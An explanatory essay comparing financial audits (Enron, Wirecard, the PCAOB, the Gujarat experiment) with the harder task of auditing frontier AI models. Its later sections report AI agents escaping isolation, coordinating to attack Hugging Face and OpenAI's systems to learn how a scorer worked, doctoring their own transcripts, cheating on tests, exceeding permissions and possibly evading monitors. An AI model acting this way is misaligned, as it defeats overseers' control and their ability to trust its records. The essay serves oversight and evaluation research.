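Each selected dollar stands for $400,000 of receivables. Since a quarter of customer A's balance is wrong, the auditors assume that a quarter of that $400,000 is wrong too. They found $10,000 of errors but project a total of $140,000.

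The auditors might still have been lucky in their sample. If 2 percent of the dollars were wrong, 150 random dollars would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times is about 0.05). So even a perfect sample would let them be 95 percent confident only that the error was below 2 percent of $60 million, or $1.2 million. The standard formula adds $237,000 for the two errors they found, which brings the ceiling to about $1.44 million. That is under their limit, so they accept the receivables and ask the company to correct the two balances.

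If the only error had been a $20,000 customer who did not exist, the auditors would have projected an error of $400,000 and a ceiling of $1.9 million. They would then have to do more work and consider whether someone had committed fraud, however small the amount.

The 5 percent figure is only a starting point. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that a smaller error can be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal transaction.

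### Enron: an auditor that gave way

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The rules at the time let a company leave such a partnership off its books if outsiders had put up at least 3 percent of the capital at their own risk. In one partnership, called Chewco, Enron's side had secretly protected the lender against part of that risk. Sampling the recorded debts would not have revealed this, because Enron had left the partnership's debts out.

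In its 1997 audit, Arthur Andersen proposed corrections that would have reduced Enron's profit by $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen decided that the amount was immaterial and approved the accounts. Enron had reported a profit of only $105 million that year, so by the 5 percent rule of thumb, anything over about $5 million would have been material. Andersen justified its decision by comparing the corrections with what Enron would have earned in a more normal year.

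Andersen had a great deal to lose by refusing Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. In 2001 Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

Late in 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million and went bankrupt. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded documents about the audits, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients. Its collapse left four large audit firms instead of five, which gives regulators good reason to hesitate before taking action that could put another out of business.

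### Wirecard: the bank nobody asked

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts that a trustee held for it in Asia, about a quarter of the assets on its balance sheet. The accounting firm EY approved its financial statements for a decade.

Checking a bank balance is one of the simplest steps in an audit. But the Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had gone three years without directly asking a Singapore bank about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard.

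Journalists had been questioning Wirecard's business for years, and its supervisory board eventually hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the money. By then Wirecard claimed the money was in the Philippines, but in June two banks there said the documents showing the deposits were forgeries. EY refused to approve the latest accounts. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency the same month.

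EY was the victim of an elaborate fraud, as it said, but auditors ask banks for confirmation because clients might lie. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Before Enron went bankrupt, the large American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte, one of its main competitors. Congress replaced this system in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The law also restricted the consulting work that a firm could sell to companies it audited. Three former SEC chairmen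 urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly as well, but it declined.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the audit firms do not fund the PCAOB. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for the year.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It chooses many of the audits it reviews because they look risky. Its most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditors did not have enough evidence for their opinion when they signed it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB publishes these findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

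In 2025 PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23 percent, down from 38 percent the year before (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 26% | 13% |
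| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value, so their deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections matters most. It rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The 2025 results still varied widely among the six largest firms, with rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY but 34 percent for BDO, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

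CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether the Big Four's audits improved as much as their inspection results suggest. It puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at about 1 in 14,000. The author suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected to them, partly because the four reports' dates were spread over nine weeks, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. He admits that this is speculation, since the review process is secret.

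Firms probably did improve somewhat. The Big Four's rate was already falling in 2024, before the SEC replaced most of the board, and the rate also fell sharply among smaller American firms, which have less political influence. But the inspectors may have become more lenient with everyone, or chosen different audits to examine. Audit regulators worldwide reported a slight increase in the share of audits with findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says its staff are still working out why the American rate fell.

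Auditors can also game an inspection if they know it is coming. From 2015 to 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff improved the paperwork for some of them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept inspectors out. The auditors who faced inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than a trend in the PCAOB's own findings.

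### The PCAOB's legal position

Congress set up the PCAOB as a private non-profit corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). At the time, the SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president needed good cause to remove an SEC commissioner. The Court held that this double protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will, but it let the PCAOB keep operating. It also ruled that the SEC's commissioners could lawfully appoint the board.

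An AI body structured like the PCAOB would have a better answer than FINRA to Morgan's argument that people who enforce federal law must be properly appointed officers. But its board would have little independence from the administration in office, as the PCAOB's recent history illustrates.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board announced plans in August 2026 to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

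Enforcement has fallen too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing cases completed in 2025 before Williams left and five in the rest of the year. The SEC and the PCAOB together started 39 actions against auditors that year, a third fewer than in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026).

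In May 2026 the SEC also proposed requiring an auditor's opinion on internal controls only for the largest companies. This would exempt about 80 percent of public companies, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*.

### Credit ratings as a ticket to market

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest bonds get a triple-A rating, and those below a certain grade are "speculative," or junk. At first, investors bought the rating agencies' manuals and were free to ignore the ratings. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds listed as speculative in the manuals. Regulators later used ratings to decide how much capital brokers and insurers needed and which debts money market funds could hold.

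These rules gave the private agencies' ratings regulatory force. An issuer without a good rating could not sell its bonds to many of the largest buyers, whatever those buyers thought of the bonds.

In the 1970s the main rating agencies began to charge issuers instead of investors. An issuer could then ask several agencies how they were likely to rate a bond and hire the most generous. Agencies were most tempted to be generous with mortgage securities, because a few banks created most of them and brought the agencies steady business.

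To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and divided the income into slices. Investors in the top slice got paid first, and those in the lower slices took the first losses. A pool of risky loans could therefore produce a large top slice with a triple-A rating. The rating depended on a forecast of how many borrowers would default at once, and the agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices.

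When house prices fell, the agencies cut their ratings. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate subcommittee found that the agencies had cut to junk more than 90 percent of the triple-A ratings they gave in 2006 and 2007 to securities backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit.

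Most of these downgraded bonds did not become worthless. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and found that the triple-A ones had lost an average of only 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. Government rescues of banks and the housing market probably kept the losses down. Triple-A securities that banks had built from the riskier slices of mortgage deals did far worse. Even investors who eventually got their money back saw the price of a supposedly safe asset collapse in the meantime, and investors whose rules required high ratings came under pressure to sell when prices were lowest.

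In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Senate also voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to certain issuers, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

### The Gujarat experiment

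It is hard to prove that payment by the client distorts a certifier's judgment, because a wrong rating could also be an honest mistake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The paper's own experiment is much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid and then measured the results.

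The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system looked strict, since the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. A plant that failed to file an audit report could lose its water and electricity.

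Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants in two industrial regions into two groups. One group continued under the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

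- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

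Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, the auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit. The colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but only 19 percent of the colleges' did, so the auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

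The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed group, which rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39 percent of the auditors' dust and soot readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

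About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

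The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit were therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if auditors reported their readings accurately.

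The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Applying the result elsewhere

The experiment shows that auditors who had filed false reports can become much more truthful when their incentives change. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomize the bonuses. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, if plants could still pick their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks.

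The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the re-checkers might start to collude with the auditors, as the researchers acknowledge.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for company accounts. It takes time to learn a multinational's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Only a few firms can audit the largest companies, and one of them may already sell the company other services. Central payment is easier to copy. It could remove one source of pressure on the auditors promised in the White House Accord, but only if the developers also lost the power to choose them.

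Re-checks work best when a second person can measure the same thing soon afterward. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could resample wastewater within days, but a credit rating is a forecast, so it may take years to find out whether the agency deserved a bonus. The regulator must also be willing to act on what it learns, since most of the Gujarat plants that cleaned up were those that faced severe penalties.

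Company accounts are well suited to re-checks, but the PCAOB's inspections are not quite re-checks. Its inspectors examine whether the auditors gathered enough evidence, but do not gather it again themselves. At Wirecard, an inspector who read EY's files could have noticed that they contained no letter from the Singapore bank, while someone re-checking the accounts would have written to the bank.

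## Why a model's risks are harder to verify than a company's accounts

An auditor can check a company's claim to have €1.9 billion in the bank by writing to the bank. No third party has records that could confirm a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer knows the model better than anyone else does, but even the developer has to find out what the model can do by testing it, and the tests may be wrong.

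Auditors of AI developers have weaker versions of five things that financial auditors rely on: a common standard, confirmation from outsiders, accounts that stop changing after the year ends, errors they can measure in money, and a complete list to sample from.

### What supports a financial audit, and what a model offers instead

Two auditors who apply the same accounting rules to the same invoices should get nearly the same revenue figure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that frontier models have no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to use. Existing regulations mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. An auditor can check whether the developer kept its promises, but a developer that promised very little will pass easily.

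Outside confirmation of a company's accounts works because banks and customers keep their own records and can contradict the company. Outsiders hold similar records for a few facts about a model. A cloud host, for example, knows roughly how much computing power it rented to the developer. But nobody outside the developer has a separate record of whether the model can design a virus. The nearest substitute is for an outsider to repeat the developer's test, and the developer usually controls the access needed to do that.

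A company's accounts for 2025 describe a year that has ended, while a model on sale keeps changing. The developer can alter its filters, hidden instructions or tools without retraining it, and any of these changes can affect what users can get it to do. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that it may make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

Auditors can add up the errors in a company's accounts in dollars and compare the total with a materiality threshold, such as 5 percent of profit. A model that fails ten safety tests out of a thousand could be harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on which ten it fails. Auditors also can't conclude that a whole system is safe by checking its parts separately, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software lets it take a long series of actions on its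 own. And there is no agreed threshold, comparable to materiality, for how big a change in a model should trigger a new review.

Finally, the auditors who checked 150 dollars of a manufacturer's receivables could choose them at random because the company had a list of every balance. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a model to do, so testers have to write their own questions and hope they resemble real use.

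### Past events, abilities and future behavior

These weaknesses affect some claims more than others. A developer may claim that something happened, that its model can or cannot do something, or that the model will behave in a certain way once people use it.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence an auditor can use | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | "We finished the biological tests before release" | Logs, invoices, computing records, interviews | Someone may have lost or falsified records |
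| Ability | "The model cannot break into a well-defended network" | Tests by the developer and by outsiders | A better method might bring out more ability |
| Future behavior | "The model will not attack systems outside its task" | Tests, and monitoring after release | Real use may differ from the tests |

Claims about past events are the most similar to a company's accounts. Claims about what a model can do are harder to check. A test in which a model breaks into a network shows that it can, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or more time. Claims about future behavior also depend on what millions of users will do, including some who want the model to cause harm.

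### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had an unusual chance to check past events against a developer's internal records. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sent two employees to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

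OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but on July 8 some of them began leaving messages in a software store they all used. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

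METR's team worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. Financial auditors do a similar check when they pick goods from a warehouse shelf and look for them in the inventory records. METR concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though many of the transcripts had small gaps. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the team estimated the times and tested its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve.

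The records were this complete partly because METR asked for more. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search and supplied 1,196, some of which duplicated the first batch.

Many agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found entries that did not match what the agent had done in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These were all small, obvious trial alterations, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A financial auditor has to worry about forgery by the client's managers or staff. Here, the agents under investigation made the false entries, so even an honest developer could have handed over false records.

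Many transcripts also ran to the equivalent of millions of words, too much for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. However, about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. Sol omitted a large amount of data from one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but admit they often had to rely on Sol's reading and might not have noticed if it had misled them.

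OpenAI limited the investigation too. The dates it chose excluded earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it flagged every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

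Despite these limits, METR could establish the main events fairly well. It did not try to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behavior. METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Why tests can give the wrong answer about ability

A test may understate what a model can do because of the harness, the software that presents each problem to the model and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company then turned on two settings without changing the model. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed the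 history of a long game so that the model could keep going. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, later tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard one, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none," according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so the choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8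 percent without mentioning that Sol's score came from the standard harness.

Both of Astra's scores are accurate. A tester should use the same harness on two models to compare them fairly, but needs whichever harness produces a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be. An audit standard could require developers to report both results, but someone could still build a better harness after the model goes on sale.

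The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's "time horizon," which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules for these attempts:

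| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for these tests to measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded runs that involved cheating, and then had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

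An accountant can look up whether a disputed sale counts as revenue, but whether cheating counts as success depends on what the tester wants to know. A model that finds the hidden answer has shown a skill that would be useful in a cyberattack, but not that it can write the software. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, using other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress. A financial auditor who could not count a client's stock, and had only the client's own figures and past trends to go on, would normally have to qualify the opinion.

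The test questions may also be faulty. SWE-bench is a family of tests in which models fix or extend real software and the results are checked automatically. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop using that version because of contamination, meaning that test material had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer version, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had audited that one too and withdrawn its recommendation.

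In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the whole set. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and together they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent of the set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some of the tasks' automatic checks rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete work.

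Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 percent, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. An error that large is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

OpenAI and others could look for these errors because the tasks were public. Tests of knowledge about biological weapons often have to stay secret, because the questions and answers may be dangerous and because a developer could train its model on them. Fewer people can therefore check these tests for mistakes.

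### Why good behavior in tests may not last

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

OpenAI designed this test itself, and the test covers only one kind of situation. Astra could still exceed its permissions in others.

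How much a perfect result proves also depends on the number of trials. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without any misbehavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers can look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

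Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, and the true failure rate is below that figure with 95 percent confidence. The same formula gives the 2 percent limit for an auditor who finds no errors in 150 randomly chosen dollars.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures that rate would cause in 10 million uses |
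|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

Small samples work well for common events, which is why METR could learn a lot about the completeness of its records from only 100 messages. They are much less useful for rare disasters, which are the main concern of most frontier safety rules. Large numbers of trials can also be expensive to check. METR used roughly $300 worth of computing for each transcript in its investigation. At that price, checking 3 million trials would cost more than $900 million, although METR's transcripts were extremely long and most trials would cost far less to read.

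The formula also requires independent trials, and 3,000 slight variations on one question are not independent. Testers could also have run a million trials on single agents without learning what 1,200 of them would do once they could exchange messages. METR believes that the agents on the message board achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

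Testing also relies on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell the difference could produce misleading results, much as KPMG's staff improved the paperwork for audits they knew would be inspected. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but this does not show that Sol hid an ability or behaved better because it recognized a test.

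METR found Sol's visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot use ordinary pre-release testing to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is good at evading monitors, so METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

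Deliberate misuse undermines the calculation most, because the attacker chooses which requests to try, whereas in a financial audit the auditor chooses the sample. If only one in a million ordinary requests would get past a model's safeguards, most users would never come across one. An attacker, however, keeps trying, learns from each refusal, and can reuse or share a method that works. The failure rate for ordinary requests is therefore a poor measure of the danger from attackers.

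Developers can hire skilled people to attack a model's safeguards, much as companies pay security firms to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing under strong pressure, because safeguards that stop a weak attack may not stop a determined one. If the hired attackers fail, the auditor learns that a team with a certain level of skill, time and access did not find a way through. This is useful evidence, but it does not give the probability that another attacker would succeed, and a criminal group or a foreign government may be able to try for much longer.

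A model's abilities can also grow after testing, even without retraining. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes how developers and customers get more out of a trained model by letting it make many attempts, reason for longer, or use tools and a lasting memory. In his example, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that does more work on each answer. The second model would fall below the training threshold that often defines a frontier model. A certificate that describes only the trained model also leaves out how the model is run, which is part of what determines the risk.

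### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's contributors come from universities, policy groups and organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so some have a stake in the proposal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are very rough.

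| Level | Time and cost | Access for the auditor | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
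| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; weaknesses that the whole industry shares |
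| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels still needed research. METR's evaluation of Sol seems closest to AAL-1. METR could use the model through an online interface, and it also had access to a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

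For a large developer, the scarcity of qualified auditors and reliable monitoring tools is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Even the highest levels would cost less per year than the $25 million Enron paid Andersen for its 2000 audit.

The proposal would also have auditors examine the whole company. A developer usually runs many models at once, including unreleased ones, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looked only at the best-known model could assess it correctly and still miss the greatest danger in the company. For example, about 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

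Higher assurance levels do more to verify past events than to predict a model's behavior. One sample conclusion at AAL-3 is that computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, an auditor could confirm that a developer had obeyed limits on retraining its model, even if the developer had tried to cheat. These findings would be valuable, particularly because an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving it, which would have been wrong at Wirecard. But more access can't remove all doubt about the model itself. An AAL-3 auditor could still miss an unknown weakness in the best available methods of controlling models, because the developer would not know about it either.

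The proposals on independence borrow much from company audits. A lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. Audit firms would have to keep their audits separate from consulting, disclose financial ties, and make staff wait before moving between the firm and the companies it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it could not check. A non-profit body modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would accredit and inspect the auditors under government-approved standards.

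Some of these rules fit the AI industry badly. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its income. An AI audit firm that observed a 10 percent limit would need at least ten clients, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that the firms could take on other work. Many of the people who know enough to do the audits also own shares in the developers. The proposal would let them help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead one.

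Brundage and colleagues also want to end payment by the developer, with progress by the end of 2026, and would require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid some other way. Auditors would still depend on the developer for access. METR's policy is to take no payment for its assessments, yet OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post about Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that they did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." Google's plan for a self-regulatory body could raise the same problem because it would limit what auditors may do with documents.

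### Did finance not take decades too?

Supporters of AI certification can reply that no industry began with good standards. Congress authorized self-regulation for brokers in 1938 but did not create the PCAOB until 2002, after Enron. Brundage and colleagues give similar examples from other fields. The United States required approval of new medicines only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it tightened aviation standards considerably after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. On this view, auditors should start with the imperfect tests they have and improve them through use.

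This answers some of the difficulties well. Developers and testers could agree fairly soon to report which harness they used and how they counted cheating. OpenAI observes that faulty questions are also becoming easier to find because AI models can now help check the tests. Waiting for perfect methods would leave developers to assess themselves in the meantime.

Accountants had decades to refine their rules for sales and debts, while OpenAI recommended the coding test SWE-bench Pro for only about five months. Regulators could also study financial disasters, even Enron's collapse, and write new rules in response. The worst AI accidents might do too much damage for regulators to rely on learning from them.

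Other difficulties would remain even after decades of practice. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure will still take just as many clean trials, and attackers will still choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. Researchers might one day understand the inside of a model well enough to predict its behavior without so many trials, but that would take a scientific advance, not just better audit rules.

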